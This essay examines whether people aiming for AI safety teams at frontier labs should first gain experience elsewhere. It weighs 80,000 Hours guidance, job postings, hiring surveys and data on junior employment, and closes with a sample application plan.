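# Building experience outside frontier labs before applying to their safety teams

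## What the career guides advise, and for which jobs

A graduate or junior engineer who wants to work on AI safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind can apply now, or first spend some years working or studying elsewhere to build a stronger record. These companies are called frontier labs because they build the most capable AI models. Each has safety teams, which do research or build safeguards to reduce the risks of the company's own models. Career advisers tell many newcomers to become strong engineers or researchers elsewhere before applying to these teams.

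Much of that advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want their work to do good. It relies on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, track record, contacts and credentials that make later jobs attainable. The organisation has published two long reviews, one of safety research as a career and one of frontier labs as employers. Both give more qualified advice than "get experience first".

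### The jobs in question

The main guide giving this advice is 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Most of the frontier lab work it covers is empirical, which means running experiments on existing models to find risks and test remedies. Theoretical research is closer to mathematics and offers fewer jobs.

What a newcomer needs depends mostly on the level of the role. A research contributor runs experiments and writes code within a direction others have set, and has to be very good at programming. A research lead proposes projects, sets the direction and manages a team. Leads program less and rely more on theoretical understanding and research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good in general, but it gives more weight to how well a role suits the person. It also says the line between the two roles is increasingly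 blurry at some large labs.

Some safety engineers work in implementation roles instead, putting safety methods into a lab's production systems, for instance by building the software that screens users' requests for dangerous content. The review barely covers these jobs because 80,000 Hours limited it to software roles that contribute directly to safety research. Most of the advice for contributors probably applies here too, since both jobs need strong engineers, but that is an extrapolation.

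### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours warns that safety research roles "can be very hard to get", and gives a shortage of managers as one reason. It does not explain how the shortage has this effect, but a new researcher needs someone to suggest tasks, check results and notice when a project is going nowhere. A team with too few people to do this can take on few beginners, however much money it has. The field was also very small until recently. The organisation estimated that in 2022 about 300 people in the world worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. A field of that size cannot have had many people with years of experience running safety projects.

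The organisation therefore expects that a newcomer will likely have to build career capital, possibly for several years, before reaching a high-impact role. How to build it depends on the role they want.

80,000 Hours recommends that anyone heading into empirical research, as a contributor or a lead, become a really good software engineer. It says the best ways to do this usually involve a software job at a big technology company or a promising startup. Many roles also call for machine learning engineering, which means building, training and debugging models, and 80,000 Hours thinks this too is best learned in a job. It suggests that a machine learning job outside safety is the best way for many people to find out whether the work suits them.

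Future research leads need more research experience, which they can get by working as a contributor first or by entering through academia, for example with a PhD. The organisation calls a doctorate "practically the default" for leads and says the vast majority have one. Its main benefit is practice in setting and carrying out their own research agenda. However, it takes four to six years, which are often isolating, and its value depends heavily on the supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance. The organisation recommends the degree less strongly for contributor roles. Even where a PhD would help, there are often better ways to get the same career capital, such as a job in software or machine learning engineering. It advises people who can't decide between the two kinds of role to try each through a project, an internship or work as a research assistant.

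### The qualifications

Near the top of the same review, 80,000 Hours tells readers who are already strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical contributor roles "right now", even without a background in machine learning, though such a background helps. The recommendation to get a software job first is therefore for people who are not yet strong engineers, and a developer with five good years at a technology company has already followed it.

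Preparation need not take long. 80,000 Hours knows of "exceptionally talented people" who switched to AI safety from other quantitative subjects, some of them in under a year. These are exceptional cases, and the organisation does not say how many it has seen. It tells everyone else that they don't need to know everything before they start applying, because people learn a great deal on the job, and that it is worth finding out what a particular role requires before spending hundreds of hours on study.

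The advice on machine learning engineering is circular. The best way to learn it is to get a job doing it, and 80,000 Hours writes that the best places for that are "probably leading AI companies". It also names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three places to learn empirical research. These are the companies whose safety teams the reader is preparing to join. Knowing this doesn't help readers who can't yet get an engineering job there, and those who can have little need for a preparatory job elsewhere.

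The advice is still useful despite the circle, since the best training ground is rarely the only one. But the circle changes the reason for taking an outside job, which is now that a junior engineer can get one, even though 80,000 Hours' own ranking probably makes it the second-best place to learn machine learning. The ranking also shows a gap between the two recommendations, because the review lists big technology companies and promising startups as places to learn software engineering in general. An engineer who spends three years at one of them working on payment systems will have learned software engineering but may have learned no machine learning.

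### Frontier labs as a place to learn

The second review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), strengthens the case for joining a lab early. It ranks jobs at these companies "among the best and most robust ways to gain AI-specific career capital", because the companies build the most advanced models and employ many of the people who will most influence how AI develops. Safety researchers inside them may also get stronger models, more computing power and stronger collaborators than they would outside. 80,000 Hours argues that what people learn early in their careers can matter more than the direct effect of their work, because junior employees have little direct effect and many years left to use the knowledge.

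80,000 Hours is wary of the plan to join a lab in any engineering job and move to a safety team later. It holds that the great majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, which it regards as dangerous, and it recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership and structures. It generally suggests that people considering a somewhat harmful job for what it would teach them build their career capital elsewhere.

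People who think ordinary engineering work at a frontier lab does harm have another reason to gain experience elsewhere, even if a lab has already offered them a job. This reason doesn't apply to people who think the work is harmless or who have an offer from a safety team. Much of the disagreement over this advice may come from different views about whether the work is harmful, even though the people disagreeing believe they are arguing about hiring.

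The updated review also has a list of places to work instead:

- government bodies, above all the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which have research roles and cannot match the labs' pay
- nonprofit research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research and FAR AI
- academic groups, for example at MIT, Cambridge and UC Berkeley
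- think tanks that study AI governance, some of it technical
- companies that build AI products without pushing the most powerful systems forward

Below the list, 80,000 Hours adds that readers can also learn many relevant skills in a degree or a bootcamp, or in jobs unrelated to AI, "like software engineering at a large tech firm". That job is central to the first review's advice to engineers, but here it is an afterthought. The two texts address different questions, and most of the listed alternatives are already places to do safety work. Someone who takes a post at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, gains experience outside a frontier lab without postponing safety work.

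In the original 2023 version of this review, 80,000 Hours put "Can be extremely competitive to enter" first among the drawbacks of working at a leading lab. The updated list omits this drawback, and 80,000 Hours now writes that roles aimed at reducing risk can be very hard to fill, because they demand a lot of skill, "sometimes many years of experience", and a thorough understanding of the risks and the technology. Applicants can easily struggle to get in while labs struggle to hire if most applicants lack something the labs need, which could be years of employment or something else.

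### Earlier and later versions of the advice

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (November 2018), an older guide for engineers, put the steps in a different order. It accompanied a podcast interview with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, two engineers who had made the move. The guide told strong software engineers that they might need no further preparation for some safety roles. It told those who needed machine learning skills to expect a few months of study, including at least 200 hours implementing and debugging standard algorithms, and to write to the team they hoped to join before they started studying.

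The guide's advice was based on Ziegler, who in January 2018 had strong software skills but knew only basic machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and spent about six weeks full-time studying reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and implemented a handful of algorithms, each of which took two to ten days. Ziegler then interviewed and got a job on the safety team. This is a single case from a time when the field was tiny, and the guide's writers picked it because it was a success. Ziegler also already had the software skills that the later review advises people to acquire at big technology companies.

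The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours mentions outside jobs only near the end, as a fallback. It suggests that engineers who fail to get a safety job at first could take one that teaches them useful skills, then try to switch to safety afterwards. 80,000 Hours also expected research engineering jobs outside safety at industry labs to be harder to get than jobs on the labs' safety teams, which is a further problem for anyone planning to move into safety from such a job. The organisation added a note in February 2022 saying that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that entrants needed less knowledge of safety than the guide implied.

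80,000 Hours' recent advice again treats building experience elsewhere as a fallback. In the transcript of *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), Todd, a cofounder of the organisation, tells people newly worried about AI to learn the basics of the field, talk to people in it, and apply to as many jobs and fellowships (fixed-term training programmes in the field) as they can. He says they should look for one or two years of work that teaches a useful skill, in a startup, in government or on some other cause, only if they get no offers. The longer review was still listed among the AI career paths on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* in September 2026, so a newcomer may read either version first.

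### Three claims inside "get experience first"

The common form of the advice bundles together three claims, and 80,000 Hours supports them to very different degrees.

80,000 Hours writes that some safety roles need many years of experience and that most newcomers will probably need career capital, but neither review states that frontier labs hire mostly experienced people. Career capital can be a published paper or a well-made piece of software just as easily as a job. Checking the claim about labs would take hiring figures, and neither review gives the share of recent hires who had long records.

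The claim that outside jobs build the experience labs want has firmer backing, though with limits. 80,000 Hours recommends big technology companies and startups for learning software engineering, qualifying this with "usually", and says that such engineering helps in safety research. It describes its career review as a medium-depth investigation. The review is based largely on a guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith and was reviewed by three researchers, Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton and Rohin Shah, so it reflects the judgement of people who know the field. It does not track engineers through outside jobs to see how many later joined a safety team, or compare them with engineers who applied straight away.

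The strongest claim is that waiting is better than applying now, and 80,000 Hours doesn't support it. In its review, 80,000 Hours advises strong engineers to apply, and Todd puts applying before taking a skill-building job. People seem to reason that if labs want experience and outside jobs provide it, they should get the experience first. But a person can apply this month and still take the outside job if the lab rejects them. Waiting would be better only if applying early took substantial preparation time or led to a rejection that substantially hurt later applications, or if a person with an offer from a safety team would do better by turning it down. 80,000 Hours doesn't argue for any of these in its two reviews.

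## How experienced the people hired by frontier labs are

Frontier labs' job postings provide a partial check on the claim that the labs hire mostly experienced people. Recent safety postings range from no stated number of years of experience to a request for five to ten. The numbers tend to be higher for senior researchers and for engineers who build large systems.

### What the labs ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* to help work out how trained models compute their answers. It wanted "5-10+ years of experience building software" and some experience of empirical AI research. One sample project was a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of data recorded inside models, and another involved spreading training over many processors. Few engineers learn to build systems of that size in their first job, which helps explain why Anthropic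 wanted so many years of experience.

Anthropic's job ad for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, on a team that runs experiments on keeping powerful models safe, set a looser condition. It asked for "significant" experience in software, machine learning or research engineering but did not specify a number of years. It also asked for some empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work. Candidates did not need formal credentials or every skill the job uses. Pay for both roles started at $315,000 a year, but it rose to $560,000 in interpretability and only $340,000 in Alignment Science, so Anthropic was probably open to much more senior engineers in interpretability.

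OpenAI tends to specify years of experience for senior roles. For *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, a job that includes setting research directions, it asks for at least four years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior job that includes mentoring engineers and researchers, it wants at least four years in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security research or a related field, and a strong record of publications, open-source projects or internal work. A PhD is welcome but optional for this role.

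OpenAI's other safety postings are less demanding about years of experience. Applicants for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* need no earlier experience in safety or alignment, but they do need "demonstrated strength" in research engineering, machine learning engineering or a similar field, and the ability to run loosely defined projects from start to finish. For both *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* and its Alignment Science posting, OpenAI wants strong hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. The Alignment Science posting also asks for people who "do not need close day-to-day handholding". A new graduate could meet all these requirements on paper, but most people who can train large models and work unsupervised have probably spent some years learning how, possibly in a doctorate or independent research rather than a job.

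Google DeepMind's formal experience requirements for its main safety team are fairly low. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a minimum of three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, plus experience working with research teams. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants to the same team, which Shah leads, that they don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering. The team mostly wants to know how productive an applicant will be with coding agents, the AI programs that write and run code on instruction. Applicants may use these agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect that most who choose not to will fail.

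Google DeepMind asks for more experience when the job is to put safety methods into products. For *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, it requires at least five years of software development and three years of testing, maintaining or launching software products. For *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, a research post, it requires "extensive research experience with deep learning", although it says the work depends more on general skill in assessing future risks than on specialist knowledge of them.

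Job postings are an imperfect guide to who gets hired. Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so an engineer with four good years of experience could still reasonably apply for a role that asks for "5-10+". Google DeepMind calls its three years a minimum, which sounds firmer. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, also warn that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

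### Who works at Anthropic

According to a summary on the website BestHub, in June 2026 the recruiter Sebastian Cuadros collected 5,306 LinkedIn profiles that listed Anthropic as the current employer and narrowed them to 1,680 people in engineering positions. The engineers' median experience before joining was 12.2 years, and the middle half had between 8.8 and 16.5 years. About 44% had 13 years or more, and only 50 people (3%) had less than three.

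These figures mostly reflect recent hiring, so Anthropic still favors experienced engineers. BestHub reports that 686 of the engineers joined in 2025 and another 455 by June 2026, together about two-thirds of the group.

But the analysis covers all of Anthropic's engineers, 40% of whom have backgrounds in infrastructure such as databases and distributed systems. Safety teams are a small part of such a company. Denain and Hutcheson found that all research roles together made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026, and 7% of OpenAI's. A safety team could therefore hire a much higher proportion of juniors than the rest of the company without changing the company-wide median much.

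The analysis also describes staff, not applicants, so the 3% is not a junior applicant's chance of being hired. If people with under three years of experience made up 3% of applicants, they would be getting jobs at the same rate as everyone else, but if they made up 40%, their rate would be about a twentieth of everyone else's. Their share is probably closer to 40%, since famous employers attract many graduates, but staff profiles don't show who applied.

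Cuadros has a commercial interest too. He is talent lead at Fonzi AI, which Built In's company profile, *Fonzi AI*, describes as a marketplace connecting "elite engineers" with AI startups and fast-growing technology companies. Such a business benefits from attracting experienced engineers' attention. This is a reason to want a second count, although it would be hard to produce a median of 12 years through slanted presentation alone.

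Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined and that about half have PhDs. The first figure fits the LinkedIn data well, because an engineer who spent 12 years building databases may never have trained a model. It is evidence that Anthropic hires from outside the field, not that it hires beginners. The two halves can overlap, since a physicist with a PhD and no machine learning experience would be in both.

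The PhD figure is harder to reconcile with BestHub's summary, which contrasts Cuadros's seasoned infrastructure engineers with the popular image of a lab full of PhDs. The most likely explanation is that they describe different groups. "Technical staff" presumably includes research scientists, who are the most likely to have PhDs, and a filter for engineering positions would tend to remove them. Timing may also matter. The careers page is undated, and if Anthropic wrote that sentence before 2025, it has since hired most of its current engineers. Either way, a reader shouldn't infer from the page that half of the people on an engineering team have PhDs, or from the LinkedIn data that few safety researchers do.

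Someone hoping to be one of the 3% can't start with an internship at Anthropic, which offers none according to its careers page, but the Anthropic Fellows Program gives some early-career researchers another way in. The company advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés, and a person with no employment history can have any of these. Rejected applicants can try again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience has materially changed, so applying early to Anthropic carries fairly little risk.

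### Why employers avoid people who need supervision

The best evidence on employers' reasons comes from MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship in AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, government bodies and other organisations. The study summarises their impressions and does not count who got hired. On most points, it also does not separate the frontier labs' answers from the rest.

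Like 80,000 Hours, the interviewees described a shortage of supervisors. Organisations therefore look for people who can contribute straight away with little supervision, and those people are usually experienced. Some larger organisations had senior staff to spare but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount, so being easier to supervise would not have helped a newcomer they turned away.

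MATS Research says employers want senior researchers who can set their own agendas. It also says current demand is strongest for "Iterators", research contributors who quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. These statements are in tension, but OpenAI's agent safety posting suggests how they might fit together. The company wants "strong executors" who can also take charge of an unclear project. A junior researcher who works fast but needs to be assigned each task would meet only the first requirement.

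The shortage also affects how employers judge applicants. A team that can't spare anyone to rescue a bad hire wants good evidence beforehand, and interviewees thought the best evidence was having worked with the person, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They ranked this above credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor says their students are brilliant. A known safety researcher has seen many people attempt the same kind of work and can say how an applicant compares. MATS Research concludes that fellowships are an important source of hires for this reason, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a fellowship and was raising money for it. Still, the reasoning applies wherever such a researcher closely observes someone's work. An engineer may improve in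 a software job at a bank without getting this kind of reference.

People in implementation roles build safeguards for live products, which have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research reports that people can't study this work outside frontier labs and that it demands senior engineering skill, usually gained over years in industry. The labs fill many of these roles with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

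An engineer who wants an implementation role therefore faces an awkward choice. Outside experience helps them reach the required standard, but the surest way to be considered may be to join the lab in an ordinary engineering job first, which 80,000 Hours mostly advises against. Some implementation roles are open to outside applicants, as Google DeepMind's public posting for safety mitigations shows, but probably fewer than the number of such jobs would suggest.

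### What AI tools are doing to junior hiring

AI tools are adding to the advantage of experience. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than juniors did. Experienced engineers noticed when generated code was poorly designed and sent it back with corrections, while juniors often accepted it and built tangled software that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems.

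The interviews took place in late 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so some details may be out of date. MATS Research also told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject held up. But Anthropic's leaders have described a similar change at their company.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in June 2026. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he describes a "barbell" pattern of hiring. At one end, he says, Anthropic is taking on more senior people than before because AI systems multiply the value of their ideas. At the other, its early-career hires are often already fluent with AI tools, which is one of the few clues to how the junior exceptions in the LinkedIn data were hired. Anthropic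 still hires young people, but "some teams are hiring slightly fewer of them than before".

Clark gave the example of a safety researcher who can now assign nine Claude agents a different topic each. The agents do effective work, but their research becomes formulaic without a person's direction. If that is typical, a safety team gains more from one person with good ideas than from several who can only carry out instructions. That would make a first job harder to get for the many research contributors who start out by carrying out instructions.

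Press coverage went further than Clark did. *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, published by The Decoder, is based on an interview with the magazine *Reason*. In that interview, Clark said that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" and that Anthropic was therefore hiring more very experienced people. On the podcast, Clark said that the company still hires some junior people.

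At Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he expected AI to begin affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year. He thought there was already "maybe like a slowdown in hiring" at Google DeepMind. He advised undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools, which he thought might serve them better than a traditional internship. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the same session that he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior and then the intermediate level.

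Amodei's mention of intermediate staff matters for anyone planning to spend two or three years elsewhere, because they would then be applying as an intermediate engineer, and labs might be cutting back at that level too. His forecast is about a whole workforce, not its safety teams, and his company sells the tools in question. But if the forecast is roughly right, the experience a lab requires could rise about as fast as an applicant gains it. The plan would then work only if the outside job taught judgement faster than the lab's requirements rose.

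### Which roles the claim fits

The claim that labs want experienced people holds best for implementation roles. Google DeepMind's five-year minimum and the labs' habit of hiring from their own engineering staff support it. The LinkedIn data does too, since implementation jobs are close to ordinary product engineering. The claim also fits interpretability engineering jobs like those Anthropic advertised, where much of the work is building large systems.

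This also holds for research leads, but their experience has to be relevant. Four years of building payment software would not count toward the four years in AI safety that OpenAI asks for. Someone who wants such a job needs to get into safety research somewhere, and spending years in general software engineering would delay that.

There is little evidence on how much experience research contributors have when hired. Google DeepMind asks for three years, which may include research, and several of OpenAI's postings don't specify a number. The LinkedIn analysis does not separate out safety teams, and the executives were talking about their companies as a whole. Junior applicants do seem to need proof that they have trained or tested models and worked without much help. An engineer with two years of such work may well be a better candidate than one with six years of building websites.

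## Choosing an outside job and proving skill with it

The work someone does in an outside job seems to matter more than how long they stay, so it helps to choose the job with a particular safety role in mind. Some people don't need an outside job at all, and two published tests are an easy way to find out.

### Checking readiness first

Both tests that 80,000 Hours repeats came from people who were hiring for frontier labs. The older one is from *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, published in November 2021 by Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic. Jones asked whether an engineer could, within a few weeks, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch, which is shared code that many researchers use to build models. He said engineers who could do this should apply. He liked the test because it was very close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day.

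The other test is from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which was recruiting for two alignment teams in May 2022. It told prospective research engineers that it would probably want to interview them if they shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Reproducing a paper means rebuilding the method from the written description, training the models and getting results close to the published ones. Papers often leave out small details, so much of the time goes into working out why the results don't match.

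The second half of Jones's test, which 80,000 Hours omits, was "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future." Passing required a nuanced, well-thought-out answer. It checks for what people in the field call AI safety context, meaning enough knowledge of AI risks and of an organisation's approach to discuss them with its staff.

Neither test is a hiring rule. DeepMind offered only a probable interview. In the comments on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones told a critic that engineers should apply the test to themselves, "and that's as far as it goes".

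Both tests are also older than ChatGPT, and coding agents can now do much of the work involved. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said in early 2026 that "coding is practically solved" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature*). Cherny's employer sells that agent, but even a more modest claim would change how much the tests show. A finished reproduction is weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2022, because an agent may have written most of it. Failure is now stronger evidence, since someone who can't reproduce a paper even with an agent's help is probably some way from ready.

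The tests are still worth taking in a harder form. Applicants can use agents, as Google DeepMind allows in its engineering interviews, and focus on the decisions they still make themselves. When reproducing a paper, they could write down the expected result before each run, explain any gap between their numbers and the published ones, and then run one experiment that isn't in the paper. When contributing to a library, they could fix a bug that the maintainers want fixed and defend the change in review.

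Someone who manages this has a good case for applying straight away. For anyone else, where they got stuck suggests which job they need. A person who couldn't get the model to train needs practice in machine learning, while one whose code became unmanageable as it grew needs practice in software engineering. Someone who got the reproduction to work but had no idea what to try next would probably benefit more from research training than from either.

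### Matching the job to the role

No common outside job teaches everything a safety team wants. The table gives a rough comparison, and jobs within each row vary a lot.

| Outside job | What it teaches | What it tends to leave out | Safety role it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | Changing a big shared codebase without breaking it | Machine learning, on many teams; choosing what to work on | Implementation role |
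| Startup | Working fast; turning a vague request into a finished system | Close supervision; research methods | Research contributor, if the job involves models |
| Applied machine learning company | Training, testing and debugging models | Safety questions; publishing | Research contributor |
| PhD | Choosing questions and pursuing them for years; writing papers | Large codebases; speed | Research lead |
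| Safety nonprofit or government institute | Safety research; AI safety context; references from known researchers | Work on a lab's production systems | Research contributor or lead |

Working at a large technology company may be better preparation than it looks. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind's main safety team increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and relatively fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Gemini, the company's main model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly hurt its performance on several others. Engineers at big companies constantly handle this kind of problem. Shah was describing one team, and added that research taste and machine learning skill still matter, for instance in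 building good tests of whether a safeguard works.

Applied machine learning companies are probably the best choice for a competent programmer who wants to be a research contributor. They use models for a particular purpose, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud. An applicant should ask whether they would train and test models themselves or mostly connect another company's model to a product. The second kind of job can be titled "AI engineer" yet teach very little about how models behave in training.

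Many people need time to prepare for admission to a PhD, on top of the four to six years of the degree. 80,000 Hours says that getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and that people may need a year or two as a research assistant to reach that level. The whole route could therefore take five to eight years. 80,000 Hours still thinks personal fit matters more than timelines (estimates of how soon AI will transform society), partly because students can do useful safety research during the degree and can leave if the outlook changes. That argument is weaker for someone who expects AI to automate most research within five years, because the main benefit of a PhD is learning to lead research and they might not finish in time to use it.

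People at safety nonprofits and government institutes already do safety work, and many will have no strong reason to leave. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, extends this argument to people at ordinary businesses that use AI. Banks and hospitals need people who can test how a model behaves in their setting, limit what AI agents can access and investigate incidents. The essay concedes that some work, such as studying a model's internal mechanisms, mostly has to happen at the labs. The case for staying at a bank also depends on giving considerable weight to present harms, so it will be less persuasive to people whose main worry is a future model escaping human control.

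80,000 Hours warns that jobs outside frontier labs can advance AI capabilities, just as ordinary engineering jobs inside them can. The risk is greatest in some of the jobs where people learn the most. A startup that makes large models cheaper to train could speed up every developer that uses its product, while a company that trains models to read X-rays has almost no effect on frontier AI. People who share this worry can ask who would use their work and whether it would make general-purpose models more capable.

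### How long to stay and what to publish

Employer surveys are encouraging about how much experience people need, but they mostly cover organisations other than frontier labs. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on responses from 38 people running groups that work on making advanced AI go well. Several said that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough to get hired. They excluded technical AI research roles, so the estimate doesn't apply to most of the jobs discussed here. The profiles respondents found hardest to hire included chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and people with policy experience, but not software engineers.

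BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the typical engineer they want as someone who has shipped high-quality code somewhere demanding, such as a big technology company or a fast-moving startup, and can turn vague requirements into a working system. Few applicants have five years in AI safety, so these employers accept a strong record of similar work elsewhere, which can be years of employment or "a few impressive projects". Frontier labs can pay far more and choose from more experienced people, so they may be less flexible.

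According to both surveys, applicants need evidence of what they can do. Leaders told 80,000 Hours that people should publish projects and write about their work to show employers that they are capable, energetic and reasonable. Most companies keep their code private, so two years of excellent work on a fraud model may leave an engineer with nothing to show except a line on a résumé. It helps to ask before accepting an offer whether the employer lets staff publish or contribute to open-source software, and how much of their evening projects it claims to own.

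Reproducing a paper in public is one way to show skill. 80,000 Hours suggests putting the code online or blogging about progress, and getting advice on which paper to choose before spending more than about 100 hours on it. Now that AI agents write so much of the code, an honest account of what went wrong may be the most useful part to publish, because it shows how the person reasons.

One careers adviser in the field suggests that people with little relevant experience spend about a year in an intermediate job. That is less than Google DeepMind's three-year minimum. It is better to treat a year as the earliest point to apply again, and to stay longer if they are still learning something useful.

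### An example: 18 months and 20 applications

Suppose a computer science graduate wants to be a research contributor at a frontier lab. In January 2027 they have no job, can program well, have trained only small models and have time for 20 good applications. The same adviser suggests putting about a quarter of applications into ambitious jobs, half into the main target and the rest into safer jobs that build skills. That gives the following split:

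- 5 to frontier lab safety teams
- 10 to fellowships and to junior research posts at safety nonprofits and government institutes
- 5 to machine learning or software jobs outside safety

The graduate sends all 20 by the end of February. An offer from either of the first two groups would end the plan, because the graduate would then be doing safety work. Suppose their only offer comes from a company that builds models to read medical scans, and they start there in April.

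They began reproducing a safety paper in January. If they work 15 hours a week for the first 12 weeks, then five hours a week for 24 weeks after the job starts, they can put in 300 hours by late September. If agents make the work much faster, they can use the remaining time for their own experiment.

By 30 September 2027, the reproduction is online with a written account of what failed, and at least one safety researcher has commented on it. At work, the graduate has trained or tested a model and made some decisions about how to do it. If the job has involved neither, they ask to change teams, and start looking for another job if the employer refuses.

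By 31 March 2028, after a year in the job, the applicant has published a small result of their own or had a substantial change accepted into a tool that safety researchers use. They can also explain which of the labs' safety approaches they find most promising, and why.

On **30 June 2028**, after three months on a second round of applications, they decide whether to stay, move to a different outside job or aim for a different role.

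The graduate should apply again, even before that second round, whenever they can name in one sentence an important piece of evidence missing from their last application. Publishing the reproduction in September would be enough at most employers. It might also count as the material change that lets someone reapply to Anthropic before 12 months have passed, though the company doesn't define "material change". The graduate should also apply to any new opening that fits them unusually well.

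In 2022, someone halfway through a six-month grant to move into safety asked in the comments on DeepMind's hiring post whether to apply now or three months later. Shah first guessed that it would be better to wait and prepare more, but after looking into it, advised applying now and asking for an interview in three months.

### How the plan goes wrong

The job may turn out to be routine. An engineer can close hundreds of small tickets without choosing a method or finding out whether the choice was right, and this is the work that coding agents are most likely to take over. If, after six months, the engineer can't describe a technical decision they made and what they learned from the result, that is a good warning sign. Staying another year won't fix this unless the work changes.

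Drift is harder to notice because the job may be going well. The engineer gets promoted, the evening project stops, and the second round of applications moves from spring to autumn. Each delay has a reasonable excuse, which is why the checkpoints need dates. Missing one is normal, but someone who misses two in a row has probably changed plans without deciding to. Staying may be right if they like the work and no longer want to move, but they should choose it deliberately.

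People with excellent technical records also get rejected because they lack AI safety context. When DeepMind was hiring in 2022, Shah explained that it received so many applications that it had to screen out people who weren't interested in alignment before the interviews. Shah found it hard to distinguish uninterested applicants from those who hadn't explained their interest, so the form asked about it directly. DeepMind looked for an understanding of why alignment might matter and an ability to reason about systems that don't exist yet, but it didn't expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers.

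Professionals moving from other industries often get little feedback when they are rejected, so experienced engineers may conclude that they need more experience when they already have plenty. Repeated rejections before any technical test suggest that the problem could be a lack of context about AI safety or how they present their record, while failing the technical tests suggests a lack of skill. Context takes much less time to acquire than another two years of engineering experience. BlueDot's introductory course is free and takes 30 hours. BlueDot calls context the biggest barrier for capable people, though it has an interest in saying so because it teaches the subject. A reasonable goal is to be able to discuss the main risks with a safety researcher for half an hour, including where the two of them disagree.

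### Whether the junior jobs still exist

The plan assumes that a graduate can get an outside job, which has become harder. The best evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford economists analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

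Software development is in the most exposed group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows large employment declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall for young developers, even though US software job listings have risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

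It is less clear that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points further behind employment in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for each occupation's share of workers with degrees cut this to about 9. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. The economists describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. For someone looking for work this year, the cause matters less than the shortage, though it may affect how long the shortage lasts.

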